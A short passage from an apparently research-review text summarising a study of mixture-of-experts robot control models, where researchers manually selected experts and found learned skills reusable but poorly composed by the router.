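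Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs*, went further by overriding the router. They added 16 experts to a pretrained robot model, and a router that picks experts once per short burst of movement. One expert placed held objects in three otherwise unrelated tasks, and another specialised in grasping thin handles. Six of the 16 were largely unused despite a load-balancing loss. Overall, the model performed about as well as one without experts.

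In one task, the researchers forced the robot to use a grasping expert that the router never chose for that task, and the robot grasped the mug. When they tried another expert at the same moment, the arm moved away from the mug. In another case, the gripper had moved past the object, and selecting the grasping expert again let the robot recover. Shah and colleagues conclude that the experts had learned reusable skills, but that the router failed to combine them in new ways and manual selection did better. *Attention for Compositional Modularity* reports the same weakness in other modular networks. The robot evidence is a few example movements without success rates, so it shows that an expert's skill can carry over to a new context, but not how often.
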